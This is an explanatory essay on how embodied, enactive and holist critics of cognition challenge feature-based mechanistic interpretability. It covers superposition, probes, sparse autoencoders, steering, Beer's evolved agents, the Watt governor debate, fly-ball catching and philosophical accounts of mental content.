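# Embodied and holist critiques of feature-based accounts of intelligence

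## What features are, and what the critics dispute

A feature-based account of a neural network explains what the network does by listing the properties that its internal activity encodes and tracing how they affect one another. Much of mechanistic interpretability, the research that explains a network's behaviour by its internal parts and their causal interactions, takes this approach. Its critics come mostly from philosophy, psychology and theoretical neuroscience. Some hold that cognition depends on a body and on constant exchange with an environment. Others hold that meaning belongs only to whole systems. Both groups conclude that any list of internal parts leaves out something important. The disagreement matters in practice because one major hope for the field, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), is to detect unsafe processing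 that a model's outward behaviour does not reveal.

### Activations, features and superposition

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, each of which computes one number from the numbers in earlier layers. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. Together they form a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It produces one of these vectors at every layer for every token.

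Many neurons in a network respond to several things that look unrelated to a human observer, which makes it hard to understand the network neuron by neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how researchers therefore turned from neurons to features. A feature is a property that a network's activity encodes, and most researchers take it to correspond to a direction in the space of activations. The survey also requires activity along that direction to predict the property and to influence the behaviour that goes with it.

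A layer of two neurons is enough to show the idea. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as sample features. Suppose that the French direction is (0.8, 0.6) and the dog direction is (−0.6, 0.8). For a French sentence with a passing mention of a dog, the layer might produce

h = 2 × (0.8, 0.6) + 1 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (1, 2).

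The neuron values 1 and 2 are hard to interpret on their own because both neurons respond to both properties. Multiplying each entry of h by the matching entry of the French direction and adding the results gives the strength of "French": 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 = 2. The same calculation with the dog direction gives 1. Both answers are exact because the two directions are perpendicular.

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that an activation vector is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions. The strong version covers every concept a network encodes, and the weak version covers only some. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, because some concepts seem to lie along curved surfaces instead of straight lines.

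A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, so if the two-neuron layer encodes a third feature, say "is a question", some directions must overlap. A network that encodes more features than it has dimensions is said to use superposition. Shi and colleagues consider three directions of unit length, spread evenly at 120 degrees. When only "French" is active, with strength t, the three readings are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and setting negative readings to zero restores the right answer. When all three features are active with equal strength, they cancel to give a zero activation vector, and no method of reading can distinguish this case from a sentence with none of the features. Superposition therefore works only while few features are active at once.

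When there are more directions than dimensions, no arrangement avoids overlap. For d directions of unit length in m dimensions, the squared overlaps over all ordered pairs of distinct directions sum to at least d(d − m)/m. For three directions in a plane, that minimum is 1.5, and spacing them evenly achieves it.

Mixed neurons do not prove superposition, though. In the French-and-dog example, both neurons are mixed because the feature directions are rotated away from the neurons, not because the directions overlap. Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, but a widely held one.

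### Probes, autoencoders, steering and graphs

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen property off a network's activations. The simplest kind learns a list of weights v and an offset c, and classifies the property as present when v·h + c exceeds zero, where h is the vector of activations. Researchers must name the property beforehand and supply labelled examples. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, not that the network uses it. Nor does a failed probe prove that the information is absent. Shi and colleagues describe two features that share one dimension, where one pushes the activation up and the other pushes it down. A linear reading can never account for more than half of the variation in either feature, but a rule that treats positive and negative values separately recovers both almost perfectly if they seldom occur together.

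Where nobody knows in advance which properties to look for, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of few items from a large dictionary of candidate features. An encoder turns the activation vector h into a list of coefficients z, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds h as Dz, where each column of D is one candidate direction. Training minimises

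‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes the result as an approximate decomposition into feature directions, weighted by how active each one is. A person or another language model then inspects the passages on which a feature is most active and proposes a description, which becomes its label.

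Steering tests whether a direction affects a network's output. While the network runs, researchers add a multiple of the direction to the activations, so that h becomes h + αv, and observe the output. They often obtain v by averaging the activations for two contrasting kinds of text and subtracting one average from the other. If adding the French direction turns the continuation into French, the direction has a causal influence on the language of the output. This result is weaker evidence about how the network ordinarily determines the language because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the added vector may act on several features at once or through a pathway that the network does not normally use.

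Attribution graphs are the most ambitious of these tools. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic first find features and then trace how these interact. They train a more readable substitute for some of the network's components and draw a graph of the computation on one prompt. The nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the candidate outputs, and error terms for whatever the substitute fails to reproduce. The weight of an edge is the source's activity multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target, so the weights of the edges entering a feature add up to its total input. For a prompt that ends in the middle of an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for the first letter of each word to the output "DAG".

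The graph has known limitations. The method holds fixed which earlier tokens the network draws on, so the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why. The substitute may also produce the same output by a different mechanism from the original network's, so Ameisen and colleagues disturb features in the original and check whether the effects agree with the graph.

These tools support claims of very different strength, and Shi and colleagues arrange such claims on a scale of six levels:

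- some decoder can extract information about the feature from the activations;
- a stated kind of decoder reads the feature's value to a stated accuracy;
- researchers have recovered the feature's direction itself;
- a reconstruction can replace the activations without changing the network's behaviour;
- intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the pathway that researchers claim;
- the feature-level account predicts results to which nobody fitted it.

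A successful probe supports one of the modest claims near the top of this list. The critics mostly dispute the last one, the claim to have explained the system.

### The picture behind the methods

Together, the methods suggest a picture of networks that rests on three assumptions: that a network has parts that carry content, that researchers can list those parts, and that the list, with the causal links among the parts, explains what the system does. According to Williams and colleagues, a core, if not universal, working assumption of the field is that networks are mechanisms whose fundamental components are features.

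To say that features have content is to treat them as representations. A representation is an internal state that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it. Its content is what it stands for, or what it represents as true of that thing. Smoke is a reliable sign of fire, but it doesn't represent fire, because it can't be wrong about it. A direction that correlates with mentions of dogs may likewise be only a sign of them, and something further has to make it a representation. The word "feature" obscures this step because people use it for both the direction inside the network and the property outside it. Williams and colleagues use terms from philosophy to separate the two, calling the direction the *vehicle* and the property it stands for the content. A complete catalogue of vehicles could still leave open what any of them represents.

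Not all defenders of interpretability expect a single correct list of a network's parts. Williams and colleagues, for example, reject the idea of a "one true decomposition". Biologists study organisms at the level of organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one, and on this view a division of a network into parts is good if it helps with prediction, understanding or control. Some doubts about features also come from within the field. Barez and colleagues mention the suggestion that features may not always exist as separate objects and may instead emerge from the dynamics of circuits, the sub-networks that carry out particular computations. Researchers have to measure how stable and complete actual feature lists are.

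The assumption that the list explains the system draws on a respectable model of explanation. In biology, a mechanistic explanation identifies a set of parts and activities whose organisation produces the phenomenon. But researchers learn what a part does partly by seeing what it contributes to the behaviour of the larger system, and Williams and colleagues urge interpretability researchers to combine evidence about parts more closely with evidence about the whole. How much someone needs the three assumptions depends on their goal. A company that wants to flag one kind of output can use a probe and remain agnostic about all three, but someone who hopes to understand a model completely needs each of them in a fairly strong form.

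### What the critics put in its place

Most of the critics start from the relation between a system and its surroundings. Coupling is a relation in which two systems continuously influence each other's changes. If x is the state of an organism and y the state of its environment, a coupled pair obeys equations of the form

dx/dt = f(x, y) and dy/dt = g(x, y),

so that neither equation has a solution without the other. If x dropped out of g, the environment would drive the organism and get nothing back.

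In a closed loop, a system's outputs alter its later inputs. The loop need not be continuous. Two people playing chess by post form a closed loop that advances one letter at a time. A language model answering a single question is in a narrow loop, since each token it produces joins the text from which it predicts the next. If the same model controls a web browser or a robot, it receives inputs that its own actions have changed. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, draw a similar contrast between learning from a fixed dataset and reinforcement learning, in which an agent gathers its own data by acting and receiving feedback. They see a structural resemblance between reinforcement learning and the embodied view of mind, but warn against treating the two as equivalent.

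The critics belong to several schools. Ecological psychology, which goes back to James Gibson, holds that animals perceive *affordances*, the possibilities for action that surroundings offer to a particular kind of body. Dynamical cognitive science uses equations to describe how brain, body and environment change together, usually instead of describing computations over stored symbols. Enactivism holds that cognition is an organism making sense of its surroundings, not manipulating inner representations. Many enactivists trace this sense-making to autopoiesis, the process by which a system such as a living cell continually produces its own components and boundary. Active inference, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's account, treats perception and action as two ways of reducing free energy, an upper bound on how improbable an observation is under the organism's model of what caused it. Biological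 naturalism, as the neuroscientist Anil Seth uses the term, is the view that only living systems, though not necessarily all of them, can be conscious.

The critics share no common doctrine. Enactivists tend to distrust talk of inner models, while active inference has a model at its centre. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the label "4E cognition" (embodied, embedded, extended, enactive) arose at academic meetings in 2006 and 2007 to group approaches that shared an aim more than a theory.

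### Meaning, intelligence and consciousness

The critics make claims about at least three subjects. Some claims are about meaning, or what makes an internal state be about one thing and not another. Others are about intelligence, or what a system needs in order to solve problems and act competently. Still others are about consciousness, or whether the system has any experience at all. An argument about one of these subjects needs further premises to support a conclusion about another. Even if Seth is right that only living things can be conscious, a lifeless network might still be able to plan a route, and some of its internal states might still be about roads.

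Some critics do supply the further premises. In the enactive tradition that Rafiee and Sutton describe, a living system must keep itself going, so some things help it and others harm it, and its surroundings therefore have significance for it. On this view, meaning and cognition both arise from self-maintenance. This is a substantive theory, and a reader may accept its account of organisms but doubt that only organisms can have meaningful states.

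The same authors write that "the world is not a fixed set of features". Here "features" means aspects of the surroundings, not directions in a space of activations. A network has finitely many neurons and connections even if the world is inexhaustible, so the remark does not show that the network's parts cannot be listed. It bears more on whether a fixed label such as "mentions a dog" can capture what a direction is about in every situation where it becomes active.

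### Cause, explanation and constitution

Claims about the environment also differ in strength. When a person multiplies 47 by 86 on paper, the weakest claim is that the marks on the page causally influence what she thinks next. A stronger claim is that nobody can explain her thinking without describing the page, because the layout in columns accounts for the order of her steps. The strongest is that the writing is part of the calculation, just as her brain activity is. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls cognition *embedded* when the environment may causally influence the processes that constitute it, and *extended* when some feature of the environment is itself a constituent.

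Calling cognition "embodied" can mean that the body affects cognition or that the body is part of what cognition consists of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* (2011) allows both meanings, since it defines the term by a "significant causal or physically constitutive role" for the body beyond the brain. The encyclopedia also records a standing objection that theorists of embodiment claim a constitutive role for the body where the role is merely causal.

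Whether a feature list is adequate depends on the environment's role in cognition. Every interpretability researcher accepts that the environment causes changes in a network, since networks have inputs. If the environment is also needed to explain cognition, a feature list may be accurate but insufficient, just as a full description of a key doesn't explain the shape of its teeth unless it mentions the lock. The list omits part of the process it was supposed to describe only if the environment is itself part of cognition.

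### Holism and embodiment

Holism is the view that parts have meaning only within a whole. A piece of wood is a bishop in chess only because of the rules that govern it and the other pieces. A holist about neural networks would say that a direction means "dog" only through its relations to other directions and to the later layers that respond to it. Holism does not require a body, because everything that fixes the meaning of a network's parts could lie inside the network.

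Embodiment is a thesis about how far the whole extends. Gallagher's *Embodied and Enactive Approaches to Cognition* (2023) states the general idea that bodily processes outside the nervous system, and the body's coupling with its environment, play important roles in cognition. One can accept this but reject holism, by treating neurons, muscles and tools as separate parts, each with its own function. The philosopher Alvin Goldman defends a conservative form of embodiment, in which the relevant items are representations in the brain that originally served to track or control the body. Enactivists commonly combine embodiment with holism, which is one reason people confuse the two.

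The word "holistic" adds to the trouble. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) recommend mechanistic interpretability because it aims at holistic explanation, meaning an account of a trained network's entire functional organisation. They propose to produce this account by taking the network apart with methods from the life sciences, and they see no conflict between the goal and the method.

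Holism and embodiment require different tests. Researchers can test holism about a network entirely on a computer, by checking whether a direction keeps its role when the rest of the network's activity changes. To test embodiment, they have to vary the body or surroundings while keeping the internals the same, then check for changes in what the system does or what its states are about.

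## How behaviour can arise from brain, body and environment together

The case for embodiment relies on a few tasks that researchers can describe with a small number of equations. In each, an agent does something that seems to require an internal plan or picture, but does it by continuously interacting with its surroundings. The agents include baseball players, the governor of a steam engine and simulated creatures with fourteen neurons. Philosophers and scientists still disagree about how much can be concluded from these examples.

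### Two coupled equations

The cognitive scientist Randall Beer (1995), in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, modelled an agent and its environment as a coupled pair in which both are responsible for what the agent does. In symbols,

x′ = A(x, S(y)) and y′ = E(y, M(x)),

where a prime marks a rate of change. Here x is the state of the agent's nervous system, and y is the state of everything else that matters to the task, including the position of the agent's body. S stands for sensing, since the nervous system has access only to some aspects of y. M stands for acting, since only some of the nervous system's activity moves anything. A and E are the rules by which each side changes.

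A toy example shows how behaviour can belong to an agent and its environment together. The agent's state x follows the rule x′ = y, and the environment's state y follows the rule y′ = −x. With y held at 1, x rises steadily for ever, and with x held at 1, y falls steadily for ever. When both are free to change, they oscillate with a period of 2π, although neither rule produces oscillation on its own. Whether the agent oscillates therefore depends on its environment. If the environment's rule becomes y′ = x and the agent's stays the same, the oscillation stops, and both quantities grow without limit from almost any starting point.

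However, if the experimenter records everything the agent senses during a run and plays it back to the same agent from the same starting state, the agent's rule A reproduces every step of x with no environment present. The internal rule therefore fully explains how the agent responds to its inputs, but not why it gets those inputs, which depend partly on what it did a moment earlier.

### Catching a fly ball

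Suppose a batter hits a ball straight towards a fielder, at 20 metres per second forward and 19.6 upward. Ignore air resistance, put the fielder's eye at ground level and take gravity as 9.8 metres per second squared. After t seconds the ball is 20t metres from the bat and 19.6t − 4.9t² metres high, so it lands after 4 seconds, 80 metres away. The fielder could catch it by estimating the speed and angle of the hit, calculating the landing point and running there.

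An easier way uses the angle of elevation, which is the angle between the ground and the fielder's line of sight to the ball. The tangent of this angle is the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder. If the fielder is standing at the landing point, the tangent is 0.245t, so it rises by the same amount every second. Its rise slows down if the fielder is too far back and speeds up if the fielder is too far forward.

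| Fielder | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the landing point | 0.245 | 0.490 | 0.735 |
| 10 m too deep, standing still | 0.210 | 0.392 | 0.490 |
| 10 m too shallow, standing still | 0.294 | 0.653 | 1.470 |
| Starting 10 m too deep, running in at 2.5 m/s | 0.218 | 0.436 | 0.653 |

Chapman showed in 1968 that, for a ball on a parabolic path, the tangent has zero acceleration if and only if the fielder is standing where the ball will land, and he suggested that fielders might use this to intercept it (McLeod and Dienes, 1996). A fielder who sees the tangent slowing runs forward, and one who sees it speeding up runs back. The last row of the table shows a fielder who starts too deep, cancels the slowing exactly by running forward, and meets the ball after covering the 10 metres in 4 seconds.

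The method works because the horizontal distance to the ball equals its height divided by the tangent. If the tangent has been rising steadily, it is well above zero when the ball comes down to eye level. The height is then zero, so the distance must be zero too. This reasoning doesn't assume that the ball follows a parabola. With air resistance, Chapman's rule fails for a fielder who stands still, but a fielder fast enough to keep the tangent rising steadily will still reach the ball, without needing to know where it will land.

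In the notation above, y includes the positions of both ball and fielder, S picks out how the tangent is changing, and M sets the running speed. The loop runs through the fielder's position, because his running changes what he sees next but does not affect the ball's flight.

Real fielders behave much as the theory predicts. Michaels and Oudejans (1992), in *The Optics and Actions of Catching Fly Balls*, videotaped people catching hand-thrown balls and found that the catchers' movements cancelled the optical acceleration until just before the catch. McLeod, Reed and Dienes, in *The Generalized Optic Acceleration Cancellation Theory of Catching*, extended the theory to balls that pass to one side by adding a constraint on how fast the fielder has to turn to keep looking at the ball. A simulated fielder that followed both constraints took a path the researchers could not distinguish from a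 real fielder's.

Matching paths are weak evidence, however, because a fielder who calculated the landing point might run along a similar path. Fink, Foo and Warren therefore tested the theories in virtual reality, where they could alter a ball's vertical motion in mid-flight. Eight baseball and four softball players ran freely while a headset displayed the ball (*How to Catch a Fly Ball*, Brown Alumni Magazine, 2010). The researchers compared Chapman's theory with the theory that players predict the landing point from a mental model of the trajectory, and with the theory that they run so that the ball's image seems to travel in a straight line (Brown University, 2010). The results favoured Chapman's theory.

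A reasonable objection to Chapman's method motivated the straight-line theory. *How baseball outfielders determine where to run to catch fly balls*, whose abstract ncbi rofl (2010) reprinted on Discover magazine's website, argues that people seem to be poor at telling accelerations apart. If so, it is unclear how a fielder detects the speeding up or slowing down that the method depends on, especially early in the flight.

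The fly-ball studies are good evidence that skilled fielders can catch a ball without predicting where it will land, but they don't show that fielders do without internal states that track the world. To notice that the tangent is rising more slowly, a fielder must retain something about how fast it was rising a moment ago. Whether that counts as a representation depends on what gives an internal state its content, which the next section discusses. The method also works only while the ball is in view, so a fielder who turned his back, ran and still arrived at the right place would have to be using a different one.

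### The governor

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder proposed James Watt's eighteenth-century steam engine governor as a model for thinking about the mind. Watt used it to keep an engine's flywheel turning at a constant speed despite changes in steam pressure and workload. The flywheel turned a vertical spindle, which had two hinged arms with metal balls at their ends. When the engine sped up, the arms swung outward and partly closed the steam valve. When it slowed, the arms dropped and the valve opened.

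Van Gelder contrasted this with an imaginary computational governor, which measures the flywheel's speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates a correction, adjusts the valve and starts again. Watt's device has no such steps. If θ is the angle of the arms and ω the engine's speed, then

θ″ = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′,

where n is the gearing between engine and spindle, l is the length of the arms and r is friction at the hinges. The first term throws the arms outward, the second pulls them down and the third damps their motion. Once they settle, cos θ = g/(l(nω)²). With arms half a metre long, a spindle turning at 5 radians per second holds them at about 38 degrees, and one turning at 6 holds them at about 57. A second equation makes the engine's speed depend on the valve and so on θ. The governor and the engine are therefore a coupled pair. Van Gelder concluded that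 the governor controls the engine without representing its speed, and that cognition might work in a similar way. Van Gelder (1998), in *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science*, condensed the proposal into a slogan, "cognitive agents are dynamical systems".

The philosopher William Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), replied that the governor does contain a representation. On his account, one thing represents another if it carries information about it that some user relies on to do its job. The arm angle carries information about the engine's speed, and the valve linkage uses it. Bechtel's best evidence is that Watt included the arms because the flywheel's speed can't itself open or shut a valve, so the arms had to turn it into a form that can.

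Van Gelder anticipated the claim that the governor's arm angle represents the engine's speed. He objected that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations, and that a correlation between angle and speed would not amount to one. Bechtel agrees about correlation, which is why he requires a representation to have a user. He thinks the standard explanations do appeal to the arm angle as a stand-in for speed, without calling it a representation. Van Gelder also observed that the correlation is inexact, because the arms lag behind the engine whenever its speed is changing. But representations can be out of date or wrong, and an account that allows for error can allow for a lag. Van Gelder gave most weight to his last objection, that the angle and the speed continuously determine each other, a relation he considered too subtle for one simply to stand for the other. Bechtel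 sees no conflict, since something can stand in for a quantity and also help to change it.

I̶t̶ seems fair to give Bechtel this round.

 

His criterion, though, is easy to meet. The float that shuts off the water in a cistern carries information about the water level for a valve that uses it, so it would represent the level too. If representations are that common, finding one is little evidence that a system thinks. *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg, 2020) even redescribes the governor in terms of active inference, which suggests that its equations can be interpreted in more than one way.

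Bechtel also points out that tightly coupled parts can still do distinct jobs, which matters more for feature-based accounts. In the governor, steam pressure and load set the flywheel's speed, rotation lifts the arms, and a mechanical linkage moves the valve. These three components work on different principles, and an engineer can explain the device by describing each one and how it affects the next.

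### Brooks's robots

In the 1980s, robots typically built an internal map from sensor readings, planned a route on it and then moved. The roboticist Rodney Brooks began to build robots that replaced this sequence with layers, each of which connected sensing directly to action. In one early robot, the lowest layer steered away from obstacles, a second made the robot wander, and a third sent it towards distant places that its sonar had detected. The lower layers kept working when Brooks added the higher ones.

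Another of the group's robots, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from offices. The part that controlled the arm relied on the state of the world instead of an internal message that the robot had reached a can. It started to move the arm when the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed when something interrupted a beam between its fingers. Rafiee and Sutton quote the slogan that Brooks drew from this approach, "the world is its own best model." The slogan means that the surroundings hold the most current and detailed information about themselves, so an agent can look again when it needs to know something.

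The robots show that useful behaviour doesn't require a central map. But consulting the world instead of a map works only when the relevant part of the world can be sensed. Herbert could respond to a can in front of it, but deciding today which office to visit tomorrow depends on conditions that a robot can't yet sense.

### Evolved agents

Brooks designed his robots to work without central representations, so their lack of them is unsurprising. Beer avoided deciding this in advance by using simulated evolution to find a solution. In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003), he analyses an agent that moves left and right while objects fall towards it. Its task is to catch circles and avoid diamonds.

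The agent's eye consists of seven rays spread over 30 degrees, and a ray gives a stronger signal the closer the object it meets. Seven sensory neurons feed five interneurons, which affect one another and drive two motor neurons. Leaving aside an adjustable gain on the sensory neurons, each neuron follows

τᵢsᵢ′ = −sᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(sⱼ + θⱼ) + Iᵢ.

Here sᵢ is the neuron's state, τᵢ determines how slowly it responds, wⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from neuron j, θⱼ is a bias, σ maps its input to the range from 0 to 1, and Iᵢ is any input from the eye. Because neurons respond slowly, the agent's reaction depends on recent events as well as what it senses now.

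An evolutionary search adjusted the connections, biases and time constants. It tested each candidate on 24 trials, giving higher scores for ending close to circles and far from diamonds. Seven of fourteen searches produced agents that scored above 90 per cent. After 80 generations, the best agent scored 99.83 per cent on the original trials and 97.08 per cent on 10,000 trials with random starting positions.

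This agent first centres itself under the object and then scans back and forth beneath it. If the object is a circle, the scans shrink until the agent is directly underneath, but if it is a diamond, the agent moves away. The scanning probably helps because the agent's seven rays give a very coarse image, in which the two shapes initially look almost the same. Beer tested other shapes and found that the agent relies mainly on width. The circles are 30 units wide and the diamonds about 42, and the agent switches from catching to avoiding at a width of about 33.

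He also swapped one shape for the other in mid-fall to find out when the agent commits to a response, and found no single moment. Until the behaviour was nearly over, the agent would be committed to catching at one point, open to change shortly afterwards and then committed again.

When objects were held still 75 units away, the agent centred itself under a circle and avoided a diamond. At 50 units, with the same network and shapes, it avoided the circle and centred itself under the diamond. Beer concludes that the network alone does not "know" the difference between circles and diamonds, because the distinction emerges only as the object falls and the agent moves. The agent would not ordinarily meet an uncaught circle at 50 units, so the test conditions were abnormal, but the result does show that the agent's skill depends on the normal course of events.

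Beer mapped when each interneuron in the network was active. He found no detectors for circles or corners and no evidence that the interneurons encoded width. The same interneurons were active at several points in both kinds of trial. A probe trained on all five interneurons together might still recover the width.

Beer could still trace the end of scanning to a particular connection inside the agent. Interneuron 9 drives movement from left to right, and on the last scan before a catch, interneuron 12 becomes active and shuts interneuron 9 off. He predicted that briefly cutting the connection from 12 to 9 at that moment would make the agent overshoot the circle and avoid it, and it did. Interpretability researchers use the same kind of test when they intervene on a feature. Beer writes that explaining how the coupled behaviour arises requires taking the system apart and studying how the components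 interact. The philosopher Carlos Zednik (2011) therefore classes this analysis as a mechanistic explanation whose parts include the environment.

Other embodied researchers have no interest in parts. Richmond, Bowen and colleagues, in *Imposing vs finding unity*, cite Anthony Chemero, who rejects the search for underlying mechanisms and looks for equations that predict behaviour directly. One of his main examples is the Haken–Kelso–Bunz model of rhythmic coordination. If φ is the difference in phase between two fingers that someone is wagging, the model has

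φ′ = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ.

When b/a is above 1/4, people can keep their fingers moving either in step or alternately. As they speed up, the ratio falls, and below 1/4 only moving in step is stable. The equation predicts the abrupt switch that people make, although it has no terms for neurons or muscles. Embodied research therefore gives mixed evidence on whether behaviour has to be explained through parts, since Beer needed them and this model does not.

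Eduardo Izquierdo and Thomas Buhrmann (2008) came closer to a direct test of embodiment by varying the body and keeping the network the same. They evolved one small network to control two simulated bodies. The network walks in a body with a leg and climbs a chemical gradient in the other. Someone who had only the list of connection strengths, which are identical in both cases, could not tell which task the network was performing without knowing which body it was in. The result is a weaker objection to methods that record the network's activity, because the two bodies supply different inputs and the activity may well differ too. One could also describe the network as containing both abilities, with the body determining which one appears.

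### Things that are not there

The ball, the engine and Beer's falling objects are all there for the system to respond to. The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued in 1994 that such examples avoid the hard cases. These cases, which they called "representation-hungry", include problems about things that are absent or do not exist. Bechtel gives long-range planning as an example. Someone deciding whether to move house next year can't adjust to the new house in real time, so something must stand in for it.

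Beer admits that there is some truth in this criticism, but he answers that an agent needs only internal state to go beyond its immediate surroundings. If its neurons change slowly enough, past events affect how it responds now, and it can carry out a sequence of actions without an outside prompt for each step. All physical systems have internal states, so few people would call every such state a representation. But planning needs a state that varies with the options under consideration and guides the choice between them, and such a state comes close to meeting Bechtel's definition of a representation.

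Beer and Paul Williams later studied an agent that faces a modest version of the problem. One object falls and disappears, and then a second one falls. The agent has to catch the second if it is smaller than the first and avoid it if it is larger. When the agent has to choose, nothing it can see indicates the size of the first object.

Beer and Williams analysed the agent in two ways. The first analysis used information theory, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the first object has four equally likely sizes, an observer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. A neuron whose state narrows the options to two sizes carries 1 bit. Using such measures, they followed information about size through the network until it contributed to the decision. The second analysis described the agent's possible paths through its space of states. As the second object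 begins to fall, all the paths head towards one attractor, a state that draws in nearby paths. Later there are two attractors, one for catching and one for avoiding, and the agent's position in that space when they separate affects which one it reaches.

The two descriptions are compatible. Saying that the agent retains information about the first object means that different sizes leave it in distinguishable states, and those differences can send it to different attractors. In *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems*, Beer compares the two theories to lenses and argues that researchers should ask what each reveals, not which is right. *Counting with Cilia* likewise reads the work as showing that the languages of the computational and embodied camps are often consistent and complementary.

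The languages of information theory and dynamics each have a weakness. *Sources of predictive information in dynamical neural networks* compares networks evolved for the same kind of task with random networks that can't perform it. Both had similar amounts of predictive information, so a large amount doesn't show that a network can do the task. In *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, Beer concedes that the idea of a dynamical system is too weak on its own to be a scientific theory of anything, because almost everything that changes is one, including a digital computer.

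The task also doesn't determine where an agent keeps its record of the past. An agent that is free to move could record the size of the first object by where it stands, much as people leave a letter by the door to remember to post it. Another could store the size in its neurons, regardless of where it stands. Researchers therefore have to find out case by case how much of the work happens inside an agent, even when agents perform the same task.

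### Causes and constituents

A fielder's success may depend on continuous exchange with the scene in front of him, but saying that the scene is part of his cognition is a further step. The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argue that defenders of the extended mind take this step without justification. Their example is a thermostat with a metal strip that bends as the room warms, switching the heating on and off. The strip and the room are coupled, but nobody concludes that the bending extends into the room.

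Froese, Gershenson and Rosenblueth (2013), in *The Dynamically Extended Mind*, responded with a model of two simulated agents that interact by sound. They showed that the interaction has properties that cannot be reduced to the contributions of the agents in isolation. This is a good reason to study the agents together, but it does not answer Adams and Aizawa. The oscillation in the toy example at the start of this section and the steady temperature of a heated room are irreducible in the same way. Adams and Aizawa can accept that an explanation needs both parts of a system and still deny that both parts are cognitive.

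*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more ambitious enactivist reply. The objection assumes that constituents make up a thing at a single instant, as marble makes up a statue. On that assumption, a cause can't be a constituent, because causes come before their effects. But some things exist only over time. A stadium wave consists of people standing and sitting in sequence, each prompted by their neighbours and by the approaching pattern. Each person's movement causes the next, and the movements also make up the wave. If cognition is a process of this kind, events in the environment could be both causes and parts of it.

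The stadium wave shows that something can be both a cause and a part of a process, but it doesn't show which causes are parts. The spectators' movements are part of the wave, but the floodlights that let spectators see one another presumably are not, even though the wave would fail without the lights. Pafla and colleagues count as context whatever the ongoing coordination draws on, which includes sightlines but not what people are wearing. This separates relevant factors from irrelevant ones, whereas Adams and Aizawa want to separate the parts of a process from the conditions that support it.

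Much of the remaining disagreement is about what the word "cognition" refers to. If it means the whole activity of catching a ball, the ball is part of it, but if it means whatever controls the fielder's running, the ball looks more like something the controlling process responds to. The experiments on fielders and Beer's results fit either usage, because both sides accept the same equations and data.

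## What gives an internal state its meaning

Certain fibres in a frog's optic nerve become active when something small and dark moves across its field of view, and the frog strikes at it. Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described these fibres in 1959 and thought them well suited to detecting bugs. But frogs also strike at a pellet that an experimenter moves past them. The fibres' activity might therefore mean "fly", "food" or "small, dark, moving thing", which nearly always occur together in an ordinary pond.

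More careful measurement doesn't settle what the fibres' activity means. Suppose the fibres respond to 990 flies and 10 drifting seeds. The frog made ten mistakes if the activity means "fly", but none if it means "small, dark, moving thing". The broader reading fits the data better, but only because it covers everything that sets the fibres off. Someone who always chose the best-fitting reading would never find a mistake, yet a state has to be capable of being wrong to count as a representation.

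Feature labels have the same problem. A researcher may label a direction "mentions a dog" when "mentions a pet" fits nearly as well. If the direction is active on a passage about wolves, either the network has mistaken the wolves for dogs or it has correctly detected a dog-like animal. The difference matters to someone who finds a feature labelled "lying" active in a model and wants to know whether the model is lying.

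### Five accounts of content

Philosophers have tried to explain content by causes, functions, inferences, resemblances and surroundings. Each account calls for different evidence about a feature.

| Account | What fixes a state's content | What a researcher would need to know about a "dog" feature |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Whatever causes the state in the right conditions | Whether its response to wolves depends on its response to dogs |
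| Functional (teleosemantics) | The job for which selection or learning preserved the state | Why training kept it |
| Inferential role | The states that lead to it and follow from it | How it interacts with other features |
| Structural resemblance | A pattern of relations that the system shares with part of the world | Where it lies among other directions |
| Externalist | The system's surroundings and history | Where the network's words came from |

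*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) recounts Jerry Fodor's 1987 argument that causes alone can't determine what a thought means. A cow on a dark night may cause someone to think "horse", but the thought doesn't mean "horse or cow on a dark night". Fodor proposed that mistakes depend on the correct cases and not the reverse. Cows at night trigger the thought only because horses do, but horses would still trigger it if cows didn't. One could test for a similar dependence in a network by training it on text without dogs and checking whether anything still responds to wolves in the same way. Fodor's proposal doesn't help with the frog, because flies and seeds both activate its fibres by being small, dark and moving, so neither response depends on the other.

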